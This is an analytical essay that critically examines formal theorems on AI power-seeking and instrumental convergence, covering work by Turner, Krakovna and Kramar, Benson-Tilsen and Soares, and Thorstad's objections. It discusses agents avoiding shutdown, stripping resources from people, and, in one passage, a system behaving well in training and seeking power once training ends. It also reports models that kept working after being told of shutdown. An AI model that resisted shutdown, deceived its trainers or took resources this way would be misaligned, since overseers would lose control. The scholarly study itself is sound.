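The theorems compare options by relabelling states. Suppose we move the robot's off switch into a cupboard. From the desk, the robot can now go left to the cupboard and then switch off, or right to the corridor and then into the library or the garage. If we swap the labels "cupboard" and "corridor", and also "off" and "library", the visit distribution for going left turns into the one for going to the library. The options on the right therefore contain a relabelled copy of those on the left, plus the garage. The relabelling must only swap pairs of states and leave the others unchanged.

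### Keeping options open

The option theorem, as we can call it, applies to two actions when the options that follow one contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other. For most reward functions, and at every discount rate, the action with the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as the other. This requires that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action at the start. The action with the larger set also seeks at least as much POWER, provided that the agent can't return to the start after taking the other one.

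The cupboard example illustrates the proof. If the rewards are 3 for "off", 2 for the library, 1 for the garage and 0 elsewhere, then at γ = 0.9 going left is worth 8.1 × 3 = 24.3 and the best policy on the right is worth 8.1 × 2 = 16.2, so going left is optimal. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "library", and those for "cupboard" and "corridor", reverses the two values and makes going right optimal. The same swap turns each assignment that favours the left into its own counterpart that favours the right, so the assignments that favour the left can never outnumber those that favour the right.

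The reverse isn't true. If the garage has the highest reward, the robot goes right both before and after the swap. If we keep the desk, cupboard and corridor at 0, going right is optimal in four of the six ways of assigning 1, 2 and 3 to the end states.

The theorem doesn't cover the original robot, which can switch off without going to the cupboard first. It can reach the off state one step sooner than any room, so the entry in its list is 9 instead of 8.1, and no relabelling turns one list into the other. Turner and colleagues describe conditions like these as hard to satisfy.

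They also apply the idea to a robot in a room with a vase. The robot can still break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one, so most reward functions should favour not breaking it right away. In an online discussion, a critic objected that any reward function that favours an intact vase has a counterpart that favours a broken one. Turner replied that he was talking about the immediate decision and that agents might well tend to break the vase eventually. If half of the reward functions favour breaking it in the end, the theorem gives little assurance that the vase will survive.

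### Where an agent ends up

For an agent that maximizes its average reward, only where it spends its time in the long run matters, not how long it takes to get there. Turner and colleagues represent this as the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. For a robot that switches off, the off state has a share of 1. Their main theorem, which we can call the long-run theorem, compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns that matter, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set.

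It follows that an agent with several places to stay tends not to stay in any particular one. A robot might still walk through the centre of a room, but it probably won't settle there. Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave the off state, so an agent that ends up somewhere else must never have entered it.

Suppose the robot can switch off at its desk or walk to the corridor, which now leads to a library, a garage and a kitchen. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the desk and corridor have 0. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give the off state the 4, and switching off is then optimal. The other 18, three quarters of the total, give one of the rooms the 4, and switching off is then suboptimal if γ is close enough to 1.

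How close γ needs to be to 1 depends on the rewards. Let r be the reward for being off. Switching off has a value of rγ/(1 − γ), and walking to the best room has a value of 4γ²/(1 − γ), so walking is better if γ is greater than r/4. When r is at most 3, any γ above 0.75 is enough. At γ = 0.7, the robot also switches off when r is 3, so it walks to a room in only 12 of the 24 cases. When γ is below 0.5, it switches off in at least 18. If the top two rewards were 100 and 99, the threshold would be 0.99.

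Turner and colleagues proved the long-run theorem for average reward, which is the limiting case as the discount rate γ approaches 1. They also proved that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but left the theorem's connection with discount rates just below 1 to future work.

With a thousand end states instead of four, only one assignment in a thousand would favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues expect that more complex environments usually create stronger incentives of this kind, but the theorem guarantees only "at least as many". In their Pac-Man example, the game ends and stays on its final screen if a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour survival, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

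This argument can fail when outcomes are random. The critic who raised the vase problem noted that if a ghost moves at random, the player can't be sure of reaching any particular ending, so the endings available to a survivor don't contain a copy of certain death. This can reverse the count. Suppose that survival leads to one of two endings, each with a probability of one half, and that the rewards for death and the two endings are 10, 9 and 0 in some order. Dying is optimal if its reward is 10 or 9, because survival then averages at most 5, so four of the six assignments favour death. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, four of the six favour survival. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

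### Reversible actions

Optimal policies and POWER-seeking policies can differ, though the paper's title suggests they are much the same. The critic made this point about an early version of the paper, which assumed a distribution of rewards that treats all states alike. With γ close to 1, an agent has more POWER if it takes reversible actions, because it can always go back and choose something else. If its only reversible action is to stand still, a POWER-seeking agent will stand still forever.

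A robot is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room and locking behind it. It can also stay in the hall. With the random rewards described above, the hall's POWER approaches 5/6 as γ approaches 1, and each room's is 1/2. But the hall has the best reward of the five places in only one fifth of cases. In the other four fifths, the optimal policy is to leave at once, although this cuts the robot's POWER from 5/6 to 1/2.

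Turner explained that he had been defending a "drastically broadened" version of the paper. Its theorems no longer assumed that the distribution treats all states alike, and they applied to any finite MDP with the right symmetries. He agreed that an earlier claim, that it is always useful to take actions that give strictly more control over the future, was poorly worded. He also noted that the long-run theorem correctly predicts that the robot will leave the hall, since there are four rooms and one hall.

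The final paper includes its own example in which seeking POWER is a detour. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, but the second action is optimal two thirds of the time. For example, a robot might choose between walking to a lobby that eventually leads to three rooms and taking a shortcut towards two of them. The lobby leaves more options open, but it is the longer route to those two rooms.

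To draw conclusions about both POWER and optimal behaviour, we need something more like a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common when actions are irreversible, and the choice between shutdown and survival is usually one.

The critic complained that the paper never plainly explained which environments its theorems cover or why those environments matter. Turner agreed that the explanation could be clearer but said he could nearly always apply the theorems to environments he wanted to understand.

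### Dreamland

The worked case favours survival because we chose to draw one off state and three rooms. Thorstad, who had already examined these results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), turns this into an objection. He asks us to replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander around in but never leave. Nothing the agent does there, such as counting sheep, affects anyone outside.

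Suppose the robot can either go through a gate into Dreamland and choose one of nine dream rooms, or walk to the corridor and choose the library, the garage or the kitchen. It stays in the room it chooses. There are now twelve end states, each with a different reward. The highest reward is in Dreamland in three quarters of the permutations of these rewards, so most permutations now favour a harmless ending. Both routes take the same number of steps, so we can swap the gate with the corridor, and the three ordinary rooms with three of the dream rooms. The option theorem therefore applies at every discount rate.

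Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix, because developers could offer agents a large enough Dreamland instead of an off switch. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dream rooms are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but to make it they would have to give up the kind of counting that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

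If the robot gives all nine dream rooms the same reward, they amount to one end state, so there are again four rewards to assign, and three quarters of the assignments favour staying out of Dreamland. If the robot only cares about whether it is still running, we could also treat the library, the garage and the kitchen as one end state, and half of the assignments would favour each side. Deciding which differences matter to the robot means deciding something about its goals, and the theorem includes no information about those goals beyond how we drew the states.

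A defender could answer that the real world has vastly more possible end states than any Dreamland developers could build. That may well be true, but hardly any goal would distinguish between many of those states, such as those that differ only in the position of one grain of sand. Treating them all as separate outcomes is the same way of counting that makes Dreamland attractive.

Thorstad also doubts that permutations reveal much about agents even when the states are well chosen. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to reassign these values, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best option, the same three quarters as in the shutdown example. This doesn't mean he was lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn values made some assignments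 much more likely than others. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent agent that has learned values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note in a footnote that "most" gives every reassignment equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

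Turner later offered a partial answer based on simplicity, in a post whose speculation he has since disowned. Suppose simpler reward functions are more likely, with each extra bit in a function's shortest program halving its probability. Adding a short piece of code that swaps the rewards turns any program for a reward function that favours shutdown into a program for one that favours survival. If the extra code takes 10 bits, the functions that favour survival must have at least about a thousandth of the total probability of those that favour shutdown. So they can't be negligible, but this is a weak guarantee. Turner believed the true share would be much higher but didn't prove it.

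### What counts as a state

The problem has a more general version. Suppose the environment includes a log that records every action the robot chooses, even after the robot has been switched off and its actions no longer have any effect. If the robot picks one of two actions at each of three steps, there are eight possible logs, four that begin with switching off and four that begin with walking away. If every log can have its own reward, the best log is as likely to begin with switching off as with walking away, and the preference for survival disappears.

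In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, Turner makes Shah's argument about the twitching robot by counting possible histories. If nothing happens by chance, each action is followed by the same number of possible histories of actions and observations. If utility depends on the whole history, we can swap the histories that follow one action with those that follow another, so neither action is favoured.

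The critic thought this undermined the theorems. Adding a log to a world changes nothing else about it, so it would be strange if that made instrumental convergence disappear. The real world may already contain something like a log. A security camera can record everything a robot does, and in a physical system whose past we could work out from its present state, every state contains a record of its history. If the real world does contain such a log, all its states might have the same POWER.

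Turner agreed that most goals over such states create no incentive to survive, but said that people won't give AI systems goals like that. He said people will care about what happens in the world, and rewards based on that don't depend on the log. He also thought the imagined log was unlike a camera, because a destroyed robot can no longer influence what a camera records. The critic replied that we could imagine a robot shut in a box, where something still detects its choices even though they affect nothing outside.

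Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret a result that both sides accept. The critic agreed that instrumental convergence should hold for the goals that AI systems are likely to have, and suggested weighting reward functions by simplicity to reflect this. Turner agreed that the reward functions people would want to specify are highly structured. The claim that most goals favour survival therefore depends on what those goals are like, which has to be settled by evidence about AI systems and their designers. Wentworth's theorem relied on a similar premise, that utility depends only on the final state of the world.

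### From POWER to power over people

Even if we accept the way the states are drawn, POWER differs from the kind of power that worries people. It measures how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of its own possible goals. A robot that discovers a second exit from a building gains POWER without taking anything from anyone, while a robot that steals the only key may also gain POWER, but at other people's expense. The definition doesn't distinguish between these cases because the model has only one agent, and any people are part of the environment.

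Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others. They cite experiments on a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. In a game with a human, an agent that minimizes the human's empowerment becomes an adversary, and one that maximizes it becomes helpful. But these agents were changing the human's empowerment rather than increasing their own.

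Thorstad notes that an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. It would be surprising if capable agents didn't try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, but we can't infer that they would disempower anyone until we know what those goals are and what it would take to achieve them.

His other objection is that the argument changes its conclusion. The case for catastrophe needs the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but Turner and colleagues derive from their theorems that agents tend to avoid shutdown. This would help answer someone who said that we could simply switch off an AI system that was trying to take over, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect the system to try.

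The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad says the paper offers no extended argument for this conjecture, and he considers what might support it.

An agent might need resources to keep its options open, and might need to stop people from using resources to close them off. In the robot's building, locking everyone else out would then make more rooms available to it. That might be true in some buildings, but the theorems don't establish it, because it depends on what the people would otherwise do. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

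The alternative is to treat POWER-seeking itself as the danger, but this brings back the problem of the whales. Neither approach shows how much an agent would sacrifice.

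## From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems about Markov decision processes describe policies that earn the most reward possible. Developers can't compute such policies for most realistic tasks, so they train a system by trial and error and stop when it does well enough. Turner and colleagues expected future work to translate their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. They made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

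Alexander Turner, the lead author, was less careful in a blog post explaining the results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He wrote that "avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP representing a real-world task", provided the model contains a shutdown state. But he also warned that rewards in realistic tasks wouldn't be independent random numbers, and that the usefulness of an action depends on what the agent can do. For example, driving to the airport is a good start for most trips to a random point on Earth, but not for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere.

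In May 2023 Turner added a note at the top of the post. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and he expected it to harm the intuitions of researchers who read it unprepared. He objected to its "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions" in reinforcement learning.

He had always treated the theorems as more than a forecast. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he drew on the 2021 paper to argue that maximizing an objective is "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a very capable AI. On that reading, the theorems are a reason not to build agents that rank outcomes and pursue the best one.

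### What reward does during training

In the theorems, a reward function serves as the agent's goal, so swapping two rewards changes what the agent pursues. Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents optimize for.

Turner's argument mainly concerns policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms let the agent act, and when it receives a reward, they adjust its neural network to make the actions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. His example is a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations led to that result, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Even if the robot later worked out that a person causes these adjustments by pressing a button, it would have no particular reason to want the button pressed, because training never strengthened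 a tendency to seek button presses.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the trash can is the only red object in the training rooms, a robot that brings trash to red objects scores as well as one that brings trash to cans. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not make them care about doing so.

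Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy for a reward function. The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which would soon destroy a real robot.

"Reward function" can mean either the signal that developers use in training or a summary of what the trained agent pursues. The theorems require the second meaning, but developers choose only the training signal, and the theorems don't establish any connection between that signal and what the agent ends up pursuing.

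Not everyone accepts Turner's argument. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, the writer Gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The person asking wanted proofs or experiments showing how broad that range is. The disagreement is partly about words, because a learning algorithm can optimize reward while producing a policy that pursues something else. This difference is smaller for a system that plans by comparing the predicted rewards of its options. Turner later limited his claim to methods that don't use a model of the world. He also conceded that language models make reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, because they are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

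Even if Gwern is right, the counting argument still fails, because an agent that pursues its training reward has one particular goal, which its developers wrote down. To predict what the agent will do, we should examine that reward function instead of counting the ways to rearrange it.

Researchers who cite the theorems sometimes skip this step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper about agents that exploit flaws in their reward functions, cites the 2021 result to support the claim that optimizing a learned proxy for the true reward might encourage power-seeking. The word "might" makes this defensible. But a proxy is an attempt to copy the true reward, and the theorem compares rewards that have been shuffled among states, so it doesn't establish how often a slightly inaccurate copy favours seeking power.

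### Decision rules that can be redirected

Turner first moved beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which dropped the assumption that the agent maximizes reward. The paper considered any decision procedure with a parameter that someone could change, such as a reward function or a number from 1 to 6 that decides what the agent does.

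Their main example reduces the game of Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows how many of the six assignments favour dying and how many favour surviving under four decision rules. The Boltzmann rule picks outcomes at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility. The satisficing rule picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

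| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli state that two thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival under each of these rules. But by their own figures, only one third do under satisficing, and the rest are tied. Their theorem still holds for satisficing because no assignment favours death.

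The theorem rests on a property called retargetability. Let A be one set of outcomes, here just death, and B another, here the two fruits. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single fixed rearrangement of its parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this.

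Often more than one rearrangement works. Suppose n of them do, and the rearranged settings are all allowed and all different. Each setting that favours A then has n partners of its own that favour B, so among all the rearrangements of a setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. If we count ties on B's side, B's share is at least n/(n + 1). In the Pac-Man example, the ghost can swap with the cherry or the apple, so n is 2 and the guaranteed share is two thirds. If survival led to 99 different endings, it would be 99%.

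Turner and Tadepalli prove that the property holds for a long list of decision rules, as long as B contains n relabelled copies of A. The list includes the four rules in the table, choosing the best of several randomly drawn options, choosing at random from the top few per cent, and any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its parameter isn't retargetable.

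This removes the assumption of optimality, which critics had called unrealistic. But the second row of the table suggests that the result has little to do with intelligence or goals. An agent that seeks the worst outcome also avoids the ghost in four of the six cases. An agent that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time. All these agents tend to survive because we listed two ways of surviving and one way of dying, so Thorstad's Dreamland objection applies to this theorem too.

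### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli used the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how the theory applies to a richer environment. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform with five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump.

Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If we attach a reward to each first move and shuffle the rewards, "down" is the best move in only one fifth of cases. If we instead attach rewards to the places where the player can end up, most assignments favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more endings. To choose between these opposite predictions, we have to know whether training shapes what the agent does or what it tries to bring about. Turner and Tadepalli think an agent retargetable only over its moves is less worrying, but also less useful.

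They then asked whether the player would leave the first room. If each possible screen after 1,000 steps has its own reward, an agent that picks the best screen will usually leave, because far more screens lie outside the room than inside it. This count has the same weakness as the others, since nobody trains agents with a separate reward for every screen. A more realistic reward function has four numbers, one for each kind of item.

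With that kind of reward, the result depends on the learning algorithm. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that manages to explore three more rooms can find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key has the higher reward, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games where rewards are rare, explores even further, so more changes of reward will alter where it ends up.

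From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because developers want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks. They expect that once the algorithms are good enough, most reward functions will produce agents that seek power in the real world. This prediction relies on the idea that different rewards will train different internal goals into an agent, which they also label as speculation. They write that their results don't prove anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world.

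The link between usefulness and retargetability seems right, but I don't think it supports the prediction by itself.

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, so even if most possible reward functions would lead to undesirable behavior, the ones developers choose may not. The proportion of such reward functions would become relevant if training sometimes gave agents goals that nobody chose.

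### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind try to model that possibility. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward, and that training shapes its goals towards what people want. They ask which goals an agent could still have after training.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns some goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. It divides the states of an MDP into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal.

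In the game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks a goal from this set at random, with every goal equally likely. They put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. If it shuts down, it collects the reward for the shutdown state once and nothing afterwards.

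Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. The rewards for the four options are 100, 3, 2 and 1, in some order, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A room is worth nine times its reward, because the robot collects the reward at every step, whereas shutdown is worth only 0.9 times its reward. If shutdown has the reward of 100, it is worth 90 and the best room is worth 27, so the robot shuts down. If a room has the reward of 100, that room is worth 900, so the robot stays on. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 lead to shutdown and 18 don't. If all 24 fit the training data equally well and are equally likely, the robot has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown.

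In the general result, n states take the place of the rooms, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The agent must be able to keep returning to each of these states, and γ must be high enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed 1. Rewards must not be negative, and the agent must be unable to return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

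The proof swaps rewards among unvisited states and relies on the new reward function still fitting the training data. This seems to need a further condition. Suppose that during training the robot walked past an open door every day and never went in. If a swap puts a reward of 100 behind the door, going in would have been the best action, so the new function no longer fits what the robot did. The unvisited states therefore need to have been out of reach during training, or at least not worth reaching even with the swapped rewards. Krakovna and Kramar list only the reverse condition, that the training states can't be reached from the new state.

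### The assumption that every goal is equally likely

Thorstad argues that the result depends mostly on the random draw. He objects, as in his example of the old lady crossing the street, that learning makes some values much more likely than others. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time will almost certainly not steal it, because they have learned what theft is. If every set of values that fitted their past behaviour were equally likely, the chance that they would leave it alone would be at most one half. He says an AI model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, since current systems learn to represent features such as theft and apply them to new cases.

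He also objects that with infinitely many possible reward functions, "equally likely" has no clear meaning without a way of measuring sets of them, and Krakovna and Kramar leave that choice open.

The CoinRun result is evidence against the assumption that rewards in unfamiliar states are drawn at random. If they were, the agent should have gone somewhere different in each new level. Instead, it consistently ran to the end, extending one simple pattern it had learned to situations it had never seen. The pattern was the wrong one, though, which supports the worry behind the model. Thorstad describes a similar case, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

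He thinks that such errors become rarer and milder as systems gain experience of more varied environments. He told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a badly specified goal, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would act. In experiments on shutdown, some language models have kept working after being told they were about to be switched off.

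Summaries of the result often omit the random draw. Krakovna and Kramar state it in their introduction and list it among their simplifying assumptions, but their conclusion opens by saying that an agent that learns a goal from the set is likely to avoid shutdown. "Likely" has no meaning without probabilities for the goals in the set. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI systems and human override, quotes the conclusion's opening sentence. It then claims that power-seeking "is proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible", and that it is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences.

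That claim is too strong if power-seeking means taking control from people, because none of these proofs address that. *The Veto Variable* defines the term more narrowly, as a tendency to keep options open. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and that Turner's caution about reward applies to these results.

Thorstad points out that even the full theorem doesn't show that dangerous agents will be hard to shut down. That would also require showing that situations like the unfamiliar building are common, and that they include cases where the agent is about to cause a catastrophe. Krakovna and Kramar argue for neither. Thorstad does think it reasonable to worry that current training gives systems too little experience of shutdown requests, and to add more of it, but the theorem doesn't establish that training data has this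 shortcoming.

### Small changes to a safe agent

Swapping the best reward with another one is a drastic change to an agent's goals. A more practical worry is that an agent might accept shutdown in testing but resist it in use because of a small difference between the two. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines how fragile such good behaviour is. It models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that an agent can't leave. It focuses on shutdown because an agent that doesn't resist shutdown also has no plan to deceive people in order to avoid it.

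A small change in reward can reverse the optimal policy for the robot at the desk. At γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 per step while off, switching off is worth 9, and going to the library is worth 8.1 times the library's reward. If that reward is 1.10, the library is worth 8.91 and an optimal robot always switches off. If it is 1.12, the library is worth 9.07 and an optimal robot never switches off. If it were 0.5, switching off would be better by a wide margin, and a small change in reward would not affect the optimal policy.

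Part of this fragility comes from assuming an optimal robot. Under the Boltzmann rule, with the values used directly as exponents, the same change would raise the probability of going to the library only from about 48% to 52%. But such a robot refuses to switch off almost half the time even before the change. The important quantity for a trained system is its distance from the point where its behaviour changes, which we can't learn by counting permutations.

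### What ignorance about training can justify

All these results predict what an agent will do by counting what would happen if someone reassigned its values. Thorstad calls such counts motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

Turner and colleagues say that their theorems hold even if we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimize. Suppose we know that the robot at the desk gets a reward of 1 for being off and 0 everywhere else. It will switch itself off. Three of the other four ways to place the 1 would send it to the corridor, but this doesn't change our prediction.

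Thorstad suggests that the count is meant to show that if developers train many agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. But whether they would depends on how easily training could have produced other values, and the model in the 2021 paper doesn't include training.

The best reply is that we don't know what values training will produce, so we have to spread our expectations over several possibilities. Turner and colleagues give this as one reason for using a distribution of reward functions. People may know the environment where they will use a system but not the exact rewards that shaped it, or they may be reasoning about future systems whose details nobody knows. Thorstad can be confident about the person and the snake because he knows a lot about people. He accepts that bad goals in an AI system may be hard to detect, because the system is complicated and may have reasons to hide them.

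This reply justifies some spread, but the size of the spread limits the conclusion. Suppose we are 90% confident that training has produced a robot that accepts shutdown when asked, and in the remaining 10% of cases we have no idea what it values. In the unfamiliar building with three rooms, the probability that it avoids shutdown is 10% × 75% = 7.5%. With 99 rooms it is 9.9%. Adding more rooms can never raise it above 10%, so the conclusion depends mainly on that 10%, which the theorems don't supply. A 10% risk could still be far too high for a powerful system.

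Ignorance also doesn't make every possibility equally likely. Someone who doesn't know what their neighbour is cooking should still expect some meals more than others. To conclude that power-seeking is highly probable, we need a reason to think that training errors tend to produce it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument for power-seeking in trained systems that doesn't depend on counting. Suppose a capable system has ambitious goals that people don't share, and predicts that its supervisors would penalize bad behaviour. It will behave well during training and receive high rewards, which will reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Once it detects that training is over, it can seek power more directly. The argument is about how training works, and it assumes that the system has already acquired such goals.

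If it is right, good behaviour during training offers little reassurance. If Thorstad is right, training on varied examples makes such goals unlikely. The training-compatible goal set can't settle the disagreement because it contains both kinds of goal.

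## What decision theory proves about instrumental convergence

Many of the problems with the power theorems come from their use of rewards, so other researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence without a reward signal. They assume that an agent maximizes expected utility over outcomes and ask which choices are best for most utility functions. They still need assumptions about which goals AI systems will have.

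### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

The earliest of these results predates the theorems about MDPs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wanted to express Omohundro's claims about AI drives mathematically. They were answering critics who thought that a superintelligent system would leave people alone because resources are so abundant, or would trade with them because it would benefit from cooperating.

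Their model divides the universe into regions. Each region has a state, and the agent's action there determines the next state. The regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there, and actions can use up resources or produce more. Nothing happens by chance. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a strategy with the highest possible total score.

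An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns the resources put in and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best strategies leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region.
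- If those resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region.
- This remains true when the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference between the region's best and worst scores.

The proofs are short because extra resources only add to what the agent can do, so taking them from a region it ignores never lowers its total utility.

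Their example, the Bit Universe, represents each region as a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and each region has a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth.

Suppose people live in a garden whose bits are 1010, a pattern they like. The only other region is a workshop with the bits 0000, where each 1 is worth 1 point. If the agent gives the garden zero weight, it burns all four garden bits and uses the energy to change the workshop to 1111, for 4 points. If it left the garden alone, it would have to burn two workshop bits to change the other two, for 2 points.

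If the garden has a weight of 10, the agent burns two workshop bits to turn the garden's 0s into 1s, then burns a third to turn the fourth workshop bit into a 1. The garden now reads 1111, and the agent scores 41. It no longer strips the garden, but it still destroys the pattern people liked.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, in general, a powerful agent of this kind either uses up a region or reshapes it to suit its own values. They think the energy available elsewhere in the universe would not lead the agent to spare Earth. A critic who disagrees would have to show that stripping Earth as well would use more resources than it yields, and each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would trade with people only as long as trade brought in more resources than force.

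The paper also acknowledges limits to its model. The theorems don't cover when a system that can't find the best strategy would start stripping regions of resources. The model assumes sharp boundaries between regions, which the real world lacks. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent the agent's survival only crudely.

Thorstad examines this model in the longer version of his paper and finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But the argument about AI risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people.

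The third theorem does cover such agents, but Thorstad points out that it only concerns trade-offs. Nearly everyone who cares about more than one place should sometimes move resources between them. A catastrophe would require an agent to accept a trade that permanently disempowers humanity, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. He notes that moral philosophers have long discussed ways to block extreme trades, such as absolute constraints, priority for the worst off, and upper limits on utility. Designers could also give the human region a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it.

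The garden shows why a large weight may not be enough, because the agent can value a region highly and still value the wrong things about it. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent's values will differ from people's in this way. They support the assumption by citing other work, and their theorems don't make it more likely.

Thorstad also suggests multiplying each act's utility by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic. An act worth 1,000 points with a 1% chance of being judged not catastrophic would then count for only 10, less than a harmless act worth 50. This fails if utilities can be arbitrarily large, since an act worth a million points with the same 1% chance would still count for 10,000. His alternative is to ignore every act whose probability is below some threshold, which avoids this problem as long as the agent estimates the probability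 well.

### Desires drawn at random

An agent's indifference to a region is a fact about its goals, whereas Bostrom's thesis was meant to hold for almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case depends on what it means to promote a goal. He reconstructs the case as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to act that way.

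Sharadin accepts that you have an instrumental reason to do what promotes your goals, such as putting up an umbrella without holes if you want to stay dry. Convergence arguments also claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. He argues that this claim fails on two leading accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on how well an act fits a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, for example, then whether trying to seize the world's resources promotes calculating pi depends on the chance of success, the consequences of failure, and what the agent would otherwise have done. He concludes that, without some other account of promotion, convergence arguments shouldn't worry us.

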